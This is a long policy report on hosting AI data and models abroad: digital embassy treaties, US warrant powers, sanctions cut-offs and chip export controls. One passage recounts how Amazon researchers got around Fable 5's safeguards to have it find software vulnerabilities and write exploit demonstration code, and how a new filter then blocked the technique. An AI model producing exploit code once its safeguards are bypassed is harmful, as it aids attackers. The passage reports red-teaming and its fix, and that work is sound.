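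Switzerland's offer to host digital embassies comes alongside an attempt to write common rules for them. Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss state secretary for foreign affairs, was a guest at a Davos session in January 2026 on a planned framework, the World Economic Forum's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026). Switzerland has long experience of granting immunities by agreement, as it does for the international organisations in Geneva.

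The framework came out in May, in the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), which the Forum wrote with the consultancy Bain & Company. It has five dimensions:

- Political commitment: governments should choose the right partner and make arrangements that can outlast a change of leadership.
- Legal basis and scope: a treaty or a host statute should settle immunities, disputes, access, disclosure, privacy and commercial use.
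- Data management: the guest decides which data may go abroad and who may see them. The arrangement should define and log every request for access from the host or a third party, and an independent body should review the records.
- Technical safeguards: these include encryption, separation from other customers' work, and confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory while the chips process them.
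- Operational rules: operators need independent audits, continuous monitoring and regular drills in which they practise moving the work elsewhere.

The Forum intends the framework to support bilateral agreements, not replace them, so the two governments still have to agree on who may enter, who judges disputes and how much notice the guest gets. A poor country negotiating with a rich host may not get good terms. The Forum also suggests, in a single sentence, time-limited protections to stop a surge in the host's own demand from squeezing out the guest. This suggestion deserves more attention because a host has little reason to want the space that holds ten Estonian databases, but it might well want a few thousand scarce AI chips back.

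The Forum also suggests that governments start with trusted political allies. Estonia did so by choosing Luxembourg, a fellow member of the EU and NATO. The best-established digital embassy therefore relies on an alliance, and its success is little evidence of how a neutral host would treat a guest if a great power applied pressure.

### Police with a warrant for the weights

Suppose Brazil's health ministry keeps its own copy of its AI model's weights in a neutral country. A prosecutor there suspects that the developer trained the model on stolen data, and the police arrive with a warrant for the weights.

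If Brazil has an agreement worded like Estonia's and owns the servers, the host country's police cannot legally enter the server room without permission from Brazil's representative. If the representative refuses, the prosecutor can only ask Brazil to cooperate. If the police enter anyway, the host has broken a treaty and Brazil can take it to arbitration. But the tribunal could take three months or more to assemble, while the police could copy the disks in perhaps an afternoon. The arbitrators might order the host to destroy the copies, but Brazil could not be certain that it had destroyed them all.

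Police who can't enter the room could instead detain a Brazilian engineer at her flat and demand the password, because the Estonian agreement gives people no immunity. Brazil could protest that this was an indirect search of its archives, but it would do better to negotiate immunity for its engineers beforehand or keep the passwords in Brasília.

Under a statute like Bahrain's, the ministry rents a cloud service, and the provider's staff meet the police. If the host has designated Brazil, the staff can object that only Brazilian courts have jurisdiction over the weights. A judge who applies the statute should then refuse to enforce the warrant, but that judge works for the host state, and Brazil has no outside tribunal to turn to. The police might also come to seize the servers in another case, such as a tax case against the provider. The statute gives them no authority over the data on the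 disks, but it doesn't expressly stop them from removing the disks. In a Saudi virtual hub, the prosecutor might not need a separate case, because the authorities could invoke their power to act against harmful content.

An ordinary hosting contract gives the ministry much less protection. The host's law applies, and the provider has to obey a valid warrant. A customer can insist on a clause requiring the provider to warn it of orders and challenge doubtful ones in court, but the host's law may forbid the warning. Brazil could plead state immunity, the rule that shields much of a foreign government's non-commercial property from other states' courts. However, it would have to argue this before the host's judges, quite possibly after the police had taken the weights. A private customer could not claim state immunity.

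### Where the model fits AI badly

Immunity, like any other promise by a host, binds only the state that grants it, so an American company running the Brazilian ministry's servers would still have to obey an American court. Immunity also would not stop a foreign intelligence service from breaking in over the network, although a host with a duty like Luxembourg's would at least have to try to prevent it.

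A private AI developer has a more basic difficulty because it is not a state and cannot sign a treaty. To use a Saudi extended hub, it would need its own government to sign for it. Bahrain's law accepts companies directly but places their content under the authority of their home government. If the United States were a designated state, Bahraini officials would have to enforce a final American disclosure order even against an American developer that had moved its model weights there to gain some distance from Washington. The World Economic Forum notes that Bahrain allows data in its cloud centres to remain under Swiss law, so signing up through a Swiss subsidiary might work in theory, but the American parent would still have to answer to American courts.

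A joint AI project of several governments could obtain immunity more easily than a company. If it were founded by treaty, as CERN was, it could negotiate its own immunities. Luxembourg already hosted international organisations' data centres when it signed its digital embassy agreement with Estonia, according to the commentary published by the Chambre des Députés.

The wording of the Estonian agreement would also need changes to cover AI. It defines the protected equipment as assets that Estonia owns and uses to store data and information systems. A ministry that rents chips by the hour, or queries a model on a developer's servers, owns neither the equipment nor the weights. It is also doubtful whether a months-long training run counts as hosting data and information systems, and Article 7 forbids any use incompatible with the agreement's purpose. A treaty for AI should mention training,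 inference and rented hardware.

Scale matters more than wording. Estonia's yearly rent would buy roughly an hour of computing at the 100 MW site whose revenue Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put at nearly $200 million a month. The comparison is loose because Estonia brings its own servers, but the difference is still enormous. The World Economic Forum estimates that a single AI training facility may need at least 200 acres, and that the largest AI sites may draw up to 19 million litres of water a day, about as much as a city of 50,000 people. Lending a friendly government a locked room demands little of the host, whereas a training campus competes with the host's own citizens for electricity and water every day. The host can stop the campus by cutting off those supplies, without anybody entering the premises.

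Estonia's copy in Luxembourg is a backup, so losing it would not interrupt services at home. But if a ministry's only working model runs abroad, losing that model would interrupt its service at once.

### Sovereignty washing

In Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* (2026), Nighat Nighat, a researcher at the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru, calls a data embassy a bet that legal jurisdiction can replace physical control, and suspects that it may be a form of "sovereignty washing". The guest country gets legal title to its data, but foreign companies supply everything the data run on. Even Estonia had help from Microsoft in testing the idea, and from Dell EMC, Ericsson and Telia with its government cloud. Saudi Arabia's plans rest on deals with Nvidia, Google and Oracle. Nighat argues that Saudi Arabia and Bahrain are selling sovereignty as a product, and that poorer countries that buy it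 risk remaining dependent on American technology under a new name.

The best reply is that Estonia wanted its records to survive an attack on its territory without giving the host or a cloud company control over them, and wasn't trying to build its own technology. The Microsoft trial supports this reading more than it supports Nighat's, because after it Estonia wanted more control than a public cloud offered and bought its own equipment. A manufacturer can refuse to sell Estonia the next server or repair the old one, but it normally has no control over a machine already in Luxembourg, which gives Estonia a good deal of independence for a backup of ten databases.

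The reply is much weaker for AI. A guest that rents computing from an American cloud company depends on that company constantly, and immunity from the host's police does not change that. Nighat's criticism therefore applies fully to a digital embassy inside a rented cloud. It applies less if the guest owns the chips, holds the model weights and employs the engineers, although the guest will still need a foreign supplier when the chips wear out.

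## How an operator's home government reaches its data centres abroad

Even if Switzerland granted the Brazilian ministry's servers full immunity, an American prosecutor could serve a US warrant on the operator's headquarters, and an engineer in Seattle could copy the patient records that afternoon. Governments can also stop a service through the operator's headquarters, using different legal powers.

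### From Miami bank records to the CLOUD Act

American courts were ordering companies to produce records from abroad long before cloud computing. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire (2020), in *Defining the Scope of "Possession, Custody, or Control"*, trace the practice to cases in the early 1980s against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank. A grand jury investigating drug trafficking subpoenaed its Miami branch for customers' records in the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands and Antigua. The bank objected that foreign law forbade it to hand them over, but the judges gave more weight to the American interest in tracing drug money and ruled against it. Although the bank was Canadian, its Miami branch brought it under the court's authority.

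For a while, Microsoft had more success using a data centre's location to resist an American warrant. In 2013 federal agents obtained a warrant for the emails of a customer they suspected of drug trafficking. Microsoft gave them the account information it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the emails, which were in its Dublin data centre. A district court held the company in contempt. In July 2016 an appeals court reversed that decision, ruling that Congress had not meant such warrants to apply abroad, according to the case history published with the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Microsoft Corp.* (2018).

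The victory lasted 20 months, and several other federal courts refused to follow the ruling. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (*CLOUD Act*), which requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control" whether the data are inside or outside the United States. The agents got a new warrant, and the Court dropped the old case as moot. Swire and Daskal, two American law professors who wrote a guide to the Act, think the government would probably have won in the Supreme Court anyway.

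Many other countries claim a similar power, including Brazil, Norway and the United Kingdom. Belgian courts have ordered Yahoo! and Skype to produce data from outside Belgium. The EU adopted its own version, the e-evidence regulation, in 2023, and it applies from August 2026. The American power matters most because so many of the large providers are American.

To get the contents of an account, American prosecutors must show a judge probable cause to believe that someone has committed a specific crime and that the account contains evidence of it. Swire and Daskal consider this one of the strictest standards in the world. The provider may warn its customer unless a court forbids it, for example because a warning might lead to the destruction of evidence.

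A company that rents out AI chips probably falls under the Act, which covers businesses that offer the public "computer storage or processing services". Prosecutors could then demand the ministry's patient records, and the weights of a model it had stored there, if they could connect them to a crime such as the theft of trade secrets. The Act applies less clearly to a developer's own weights, because it deals with customers' data, but prosecutors could subpoena the developer, much as they did the Bank of Nova Scotia. The CLOUD Act does not give them the power to switch anything off.

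### What counts as control

Congress did not define "possession, custody, or control". Hemmings and colleagues studied how courts have read the phrase in other areas of law, and suggest thinking of two scales. One is legal control, which is how far the company has a right to the data, and the other is day-to-day control, which is how far it handles the data in practice. Complete control on either scale is usually enough for a court to order disclosure, and a moderate amount of both may be. They stress that the scales are an aid to understanding and that judges don't calculate percentages.

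Applied to a Swiss data centre, the test gives different answers for different owners:

- If an American company owns the Swiss operator and its engineers can log in from the United States, it has a great deal of both kinds of control.
- If the American parent has locked its own engineers out, it may still have legal control through its ownership.
- An American investor with a small stake and no access probably has neither.
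- A Swiss-owned operator with a sales office in New York controls its own data completely, so the main question is whether its American business gives a US court authority over it.

According to Swire and Daskal, the Act does not reach a European company that operates entirely outside the United States, because American courts have no jurisdiction over it. American prosecutors then have to ask the host government for help under a mutual legal assistance treaty. The United States made its first such treaty with Switzerland because criminals were using Swiss banking secrecy to hide money from American investigators. The treaty took effect in 1977. A customer of a purely Swiss operator can therefore expect Swiss authorities to examine an American request before anyone copies its data.

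### How a provider can object

A provider can ask the court to cancel a warrant because it has no legal basis, is unduly burdensome, violates a legal privilege or conflicts with another country's law. The CLOUD Act created a special motion for the last of these objections, and the provider must file it within 14 days. The provider can use this motion only if the customer is neither American nor resident in the United States and disclosure could break the law of a "qualifying" foreign government. To qualify, a government needs an agreement with the United States on access to data, and its own law must give providers similar rights to object.

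The judge weighs the needs of the investigation against the foreign government's interest, the penalties the provider might face abroad, the customer's links to the United States and the chance of getting the evidence by other means. While the judge decides, the provider normally has to preserve the data but does not have to hand them over. Even under a secrecy order, the provider may tell the qualifying government about the warrant if the customer is a national or resident of that government's country.

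The United Kingdom and Australia, neither of which is neutral, were the first two countries to make such agreements. Without an agreement, an operator in Switzerland could still argue that Swiss law forbids disclosure, since the Act leaves the older case law in place, although the Bank of Nova Scotia lost when it made a similar argument.

A neutral host might want an agreement so that operators could use the special motion. In return, it would have to lift legal restrictions that stop providers from complying with American orders. This requirement is awkward for a country that wants to host digital embassies. Bahrain, for example, puts a guest's content under the exclusive jurisdiction of the guest's own courts, and would probably have to make an exception for American warrants.

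### Intelligence orders and Chinese law

The CLOUD Act applies only to criminal investigations, but American intelligence agencies can use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them target foreigners outside the United States and compel providers to help. A special court reviews the general rules each year but doesn't approve individual targets, so no judge would need to find that anyone at the Brazilian ministry had committed a crime. The ministry would probably never learn of the order. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to help to many companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which may well include data-centre operators. Congress renews Section 702 for a few years at a time, and the 2024 renewal ran to April 2026, so a guest's lawyers need to check the current terms.

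China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and its Data Security Law of 2021 requires them to cooperate when security agencies collect data. Lawyers disagree about how far these duties extend to subsidiaries abroad, and the Chinese government denies that it makes companies break foreign law. But a Chinese parent company would have little hope of fighting an order in public, as Microsoft did for five years. A guest worried about the US government reading its data would gain little by choosing a Chinese operator, unless it minded the Chinese government reading it less.

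### How much foreign computing has an American operator

Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how often an operator's nationality gives a foreign government this kind of opening. For each of 193 countries, they asked the AI search tool Perplexity the same question about national computing projects, followed up by hand where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry themselves. By autumn 2024 they had identified 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries.

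Few projects publish their chip counts, so Richardson and colleagues used investment as a proxy for compute. Investment across the projects totalled $360 billion. The proxy is rough because a dollar buys different amounts of compute in different countries and large buyers get discounts.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
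| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese (including inside China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside the US and China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than one in five projects, but these account for almost half of the investment (48%) because they are larger. Their share of AI investment appears higher (56%), but this may only be because the operators of AI projects are identified more often. Operators are known for 64% of investment overall and 75% of AI investment, and American companies account for about three-quarters of the known portion in both cases.

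The American share of all investment could be anywhere from 48%, if none of the unidentified projects had an American operator, to 84%, if all of them did. Many of those projects were still at the planning stage and may not have chosen an operator. The data also predate the largest recent projects, such as the one in Abu Dhabi, and cover China poorly.

Richardson and colleagues estimate that the American government could claim jurisdiction over roughly 76% of the world's computing capacity, or 80% of AI capacity, when computing inside the United States is included. They assumed that 54% of capacity is on American soil. Using Epoch AI's newer estimate of 72% for AI compute, and assuming no American operators in China, the AI figure would be about 82%. A neutral country can still avoid American operators, but it would have to turn down the companies that build most of the large sites.

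### Swift's Swiss data centre

Swift, which carries payment messages between banks, moved data to Switzerland partly to keep the data from the American government. This move is the closest thing to a historical test of neutral hosting.

In the early 2000s Swift, a Belgian cooperative, stored every message for 124 days in two mirrored centres, one in the EU and one in the United States, so that no messages would be lost if one centre failed. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began serving subpoenas on the American centre for data to trace terrorists' money. Because the centres were mirrored, the Treasury could get messages about payments between two European banks. Swift had complied with 64 subpoenas by 2006, according to *Opinion 10/2006 on the processing of personal data* (2006) by the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection regulators. Swift copied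 the requested data into a "black box" belonging to the Americans, who ran their searches there.

Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. The regulators concluded that Swift was breaking European law, although the American subpoenas bound its American centre. Swift had negotiated limits on how the Treasury could use the data, but the regulators did not accept these as a substitute for independent supervision. DatacenterDynamics reported that in early 2007 members of the European Parliament asked Swift to stop the mirroring or move the second site out of American jurisdiction.

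Swift chose to build a new centre in Switzerland. Swift's *Distributed messaging topology enables multiple processing zones* put the cost of the redesign at €150 million and attributed the choice of Switzerland to its infrastructure, skilled staff and data protection law, without mentioning neutrality. The redesign divided traffic into two zones. Messages within Europe would be stored only in the EU and Switzerland, while transatlantic traffic would still go through the American centre, with Switzerland as the backup.

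The new system started on 1 January 2010 and cut off the Treasury's access to a significant volume of data, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2010) confirms. The Treasury regained access to the European messages by agreement. It might instead have argued, as prosecutors did against the Bank of Nova Scotia, that Swift's American branch still controlled them.

EU governments had anticipated the gap and adopted a mandate to negotiate with Washington in July 2009, five months before the data moved, according to *Agreement between the European Union and the United States of America*. They signed an interim deal that November, but the European Parliament rejected it in February 2010 and no data was transferred under it. A revised agreement took effect on 1 August, by which time storing intra-European messages at the Swiss centre had kept them from the Treasury for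 seven months.

Under the Commission's proposed text, the Treasury serves a request on Swift in the United States and sends a copy to Europol, the EU's police agency. Europol checks that the request is necessary and as narrow as possible. If Europol approves it, Swift is legally bound in the EU as well to send the data. The Treasury may not ask for data on payments within the single euro payments area. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission "broadly" satisfied with EU-US agreement* reported that, according to the Commission, the programme helped to produce more than 58,000 investigative leads for EU countries in 2019–2021.

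Moving the data gave it some protection, because the Treasury now needed Europol's approval, whereas before it had needed only a subpoena. But European governments benefited from the leads, so they wanted the Americans to have the data. A neutral host could easily take the same view of an AI model it suspected terrorists were using.

Switzerland never had to decide whether to allow access to the messages it hosted, because the EU centre also held every message in the European zone. If a guest follows the usual advice and keeps a second copy of its model in another country, the service becomes harder to shut down, but another government likewise gets a chance to demand the weights.

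### Cutting off a customer

Sanctions are the usual legal basis for ordering a company to end a service. When the US government puts a person or organisation on its sanctions list, American companies generally may not serve them anywhere in the world without a Treasury licence.

On 6 February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that the company had never stopped or suspended services to the court, according to Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC*. Microsoft acknowledged being in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the disconnection. It later apologised to a British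 parliamentary committee for an inaccuracy in its evidence about the episode, but maintained that the court had decided who had access, according to *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*.

In both versions, the prosecutor lost his account after the sanctions and the court as a whole kept its service. The versions differ on who decided to disconnect him. If Microsoft's version is right, the threat to the rest of the court's service may have been enough to make the court disconnect its prosecutor.

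On 9 October 2026 the United States extended its sanctions to the whole International Criminal Court and gave it a six-month ultimatum, according to Anderson's *US sanctions against the ICC* (2026). Reports conflict on the effect. According to *Tutkijat* (2026), from the Finnish outlet Demokraatti, the sanctions block Microsoft's services. *媒體：國際刑事法院儘管遭受制裁仍能繼續與美國IT公司合作* (2026), a summary of a Dutch newspaper story by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes a Treasury licence of the same date that lets American companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software. Sputnik's account is more specific, but second-hand. If it is correct, the court still has its software, but the licence has no fixed term and the Treasury could presumably withdraw it.

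An operator can also come under pressure from governments other than its own, in any large market where it does business. In July 2025 the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, because the Russian company Rosneft owns about 49% of it. Within days Microsoft suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension. Microsoft restored the services before the end of the month and said it was in talks with the EU about continuity of service. It did not publicly explain its legal reasoning, but its large subsidiaries and many customers in Europe gave it good reason to be cautious.

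A provider can also cut off services without a government order. In 2025 Microsoft disabled some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after its own review of press allegations, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. A guest should therefore read the operator's terms of use as carefully as the treaty with the host.

### Which remedies defeat which orders

American courts can reach data that an American company stores abroad. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without French consent. He said under oath that he could not, but that it had never happened. Both statements are plausible, and the lack of a guarantee would also apply to a data centre in Zurich.

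The main alternatives are a locally owned operator, a "sovereign cloud" and encryption with keys that only the customer holds. Companies use the term "sovereign cloud" for both foreign-owned and locally owned services. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Germany in January 2026, with European staff and a German subsidiary to run it, but Amazon still owns the subsidiary. In France, Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's cloud software under licence.

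| Arrangement | American warrant or intelligence order | Sanctions on the guest |
|---|---|---|
| American operator with local servers | Can obtain the data | Can end the service |
| Local subsidiary of an American company | Can probably obtain the data through the parent | Can end the service |
| Local operator with licensed American software | Probably can't obtain the data, if the operator has no American business and the licensor has no access | Can end updates and support, and may frighten the operator |
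| Local operator without American software or business | Can't compel the operator | May frighten the operator |
| Customer-held keys, with any operator | Obtains only encrypted data, while the data are in storage | Can end the service |

A licensed cloud gives good protection against disclosure because the American company neither owns the operator nor handles the data. It gives weaker protection against a cut-off, because the software would keep running for a while without updates but nobody would fix newly discovered security flaws. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the right to use it if necessary. This would help only if the partners had engineers who could maintain the code themselves.

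Local ownership does not always prevent a cut-off. In September 2026 the Dutch company ProcoliX gave up its contracts to supply the ICC with cloud services and secure email because it feared American sanctions, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе* (2026). The 2025 order also allows the United States to sanction those who give material support to the order's targets. A small operator might lose its bank account and its suppliers for serving one such customer. A state-owned operator would probably keep serving the customer for longer, especially if the host government promised to cover its losses.

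When customers hold their own encryption keys, an operator can obey a warrant for stored data without revealing anything useful, but customers still lose the service if the operator ends it.

The best-protected guest would therefore hold its own keys and use a local operator with no American owners, customers or software. Such operators exist, but Richardson and colleagues found American-designed chips in every AI project for which they had information, so even these operators would depend on American export licences.

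## How export controls reach chips, models and companies abroad

A Swiss-owned data centre with no American customers, investors or software is largely beyond the reach of American warrants, but it still needs chips. Nearly all of the best chips fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations let the American government decide who may buy the chips, where they may go and, since November 2026, whom a foreign data centre may serve with them. In June 2026 the department also used the regulations to bar foreigners from accessing two AI models.

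### How a chip from Taiwan comes under American law

The regulations apply to four kinds of event:

- Export: someone sends or takes a controlled item out of the United States.
- Re-export: someone sends it from one foreign country to another.
- In-country transfer: the item gets a new user or a new use within the same foreign country.
- Deemed export: someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The law treats this as an export to that person's home country.

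Suppose a Swiss operator orders servers with Nvidia's leading AI chips. Nvidia designs the chips in California, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and a Taiwanese company builds the servers and ships them to Zurich. American export regulations cover the chips even if they never enter the United States, because the foreign direct product rule applies to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment. TSMC's factories use American equipment, and the chips are powerful enough to be on the control list. The Taiwanese company may therefore need an American licence, depending on the buyer, destination and use.

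The US government can widen this jurisdiction by changing the regulations. In December 2024 it extended them to more foreign-made items, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips now applies to all destinations, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Foreign products with only a small share of American parts are often exempt from the regulations, but the newest controls on data centres have no such exemption, so they still cover an American chip built into a foreign server.

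### What a host accepts along with its chips

The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). They are open to public comment until 19 January 2027, so details may change. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on where the chips are going, who owns the buyer and whom the data centre will serve.

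Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to certain groups of countries. These groups have long included China, Russia and the Gulf states, but not Switzerland, Norway or Iceland. The November rule adds Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in those five countries if the exporter reports the shipments.

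A buyer with headquarters or a parent company in China needs a licence even if it is located elsewhere, as the bureau restated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The same applies if the headquarters or parent company is in another country under an American arms embargo.

| Buyer and use | American licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Swiss company, for a data centre in Zurich with European customers | Normally no |
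| Emirati company, for a data centre in Abu Dhabi | Yes |
| Singaporean company, for a data centre in Singapore | Yes |
| American company, for a data centre in Singapore | No, but the exporter must report it |
| Swiss subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes |
| Swiss company, for a data centre in Zurich with large Chinese customers | Yes |

The last row is new and matters most for neutral hosting. Until November, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Now anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" compute to companies from China or another embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals about 760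 H100s, less than a tenth of the number of chips in the Swiss supercomputer Alps. Morrison Foerster notes that separate sites count as one if their networks let them work as a unified whole.

The restriction also applies after delivery. A data centre that starts with European customers and later takes on large Chinese ones needs a licence at that point, even if its present owner had no part in the original sale. Operators that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The only general exception is for recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social networks.

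The bureau said in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. Data centres in a neutral country cannot treat the two powers alike under this rule, because they can sell American companies as much compute as they like but need US permission to sell Chinese companies more than a small amount. The rule could also complicate using a neutral site for mutual checks, because a Chinese developer that reran a large training job there on American chips would be receiving compute.

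The bureau can't send inspectors into a Zurich data centre without Swiss consent, but it can block future deliveries. If a country tolerates evasion, the bureau may consider import restrictions, new licence requirements or lowering the country's status in the export-control system. It can also put individual companies on the Entity List, which would bar them from buying controlled American goods without a licence. The commerce secretary can add countries to the five in consultation with one other senior official, so Washington could end Switzerland's present freedom from licence requirements.

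Hosts that do need licences must accept further conditions. Under a scheme for "validated end-users", a data centre could get approval in advance and then import chips without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to meet strict physical and cyber security standards, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. The bureau's terms for selling certain chips to China, published in the Federal Register, are tougher. Buyers there must screen customers to keep out unauthorised remote users, and a product's shipments to China may not exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States. A Gulf host will probably get terms between these two, and the restrictions on whom Gulf data centres may serve are consistent with that.

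Screening customers also makes it harder for a guest to stay anonymous, because the operator has to find out who owns each customer and may have to show American officials what it found. A government that chose a neutral host for secrecy might not want its name in those records.

A host that designed its own chips would still depend on a factory that follows American rules. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, and the November rule requires them to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Designers in countries that need licences have fewer ways to overcome this presumption, so a Swiss designer would have an easier time than an Emirati one.

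The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have been stricter. Most countries would have had a quota of chips, and the bureau would normally have refused licences beyond it, while 18 allies and partners could have bought freely, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain. Norway and Germany were among the 18, but Switzerland and Austria were not, so permanent neutrality did not give them preferential access. The rule would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it, including the category for model weights.

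### The order of 12 June 2026

The government found another way to control a model. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards. They had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government about this.

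Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The company would now need a licence to send either model abroad or to give access to any foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick gave it 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that he also threatened criminal charges. His stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

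Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. It announced this that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its later tests, several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration code. If those tests are right, the order denied foreign intelligence services very little, because they already had access to some of those models.

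The government lifted the controls in two stages. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to listed organisations and their foreign employees without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his finding that the company had made "significant progress" with the government. He also restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff but kept the controls on Fable 5. On 30 June the government lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

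By then Anthropic had made some concessions, listed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about misuse, and computing capacity for tests. HSF Kramer adds that the company changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' nationality. Next time it might be able to cut off only foreigners, and the government would then face fewer complaints from American customers.

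Being a US ally gave little protection. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). All the organisations on the list of 26 June were American. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over which foreign partners could have Mythos. OpenAI, which had received no such order, first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request. CEPA, a Washington think tank, described Europeans as angry and defenders against cyberattacks as worse off. The G7 governments discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", which neutral countries have reason to worry about, since governments tend to trust their allies first.

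The day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana advertised a model "without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, describe all three announcements as responses to the order. The advertising may have been, but a large model can't be trained in a day or two, so much of the work must have been done before the order.

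Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that a ban on foreign nationals bars most of the American labs' engineers from their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff were born abroad. This overstates the effect, because the regulations exempt citizens and lawful permanent residents, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other.

### Is access an export?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, in which the bureau privately tells a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department had sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), it had never used one so broadly.

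According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the bureau require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Those countries include China and Russia, but the order applied equally to Canadian and Swiss nationals.

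The most disputed question is whether using a model counts as receiving it. Someone who types a question into Fable gets an answer, but the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that letting foreigners use software remotely is not an export if they receive no code or controlled technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it.

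Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares access to the model with access to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the object code with a lot of work, but the regulations don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The government's best argument for controlling access to Fable is distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If giving someone object code doesn't count as releasing the source code, even though they might be able to reconstruct it, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with Fable a release of the model.

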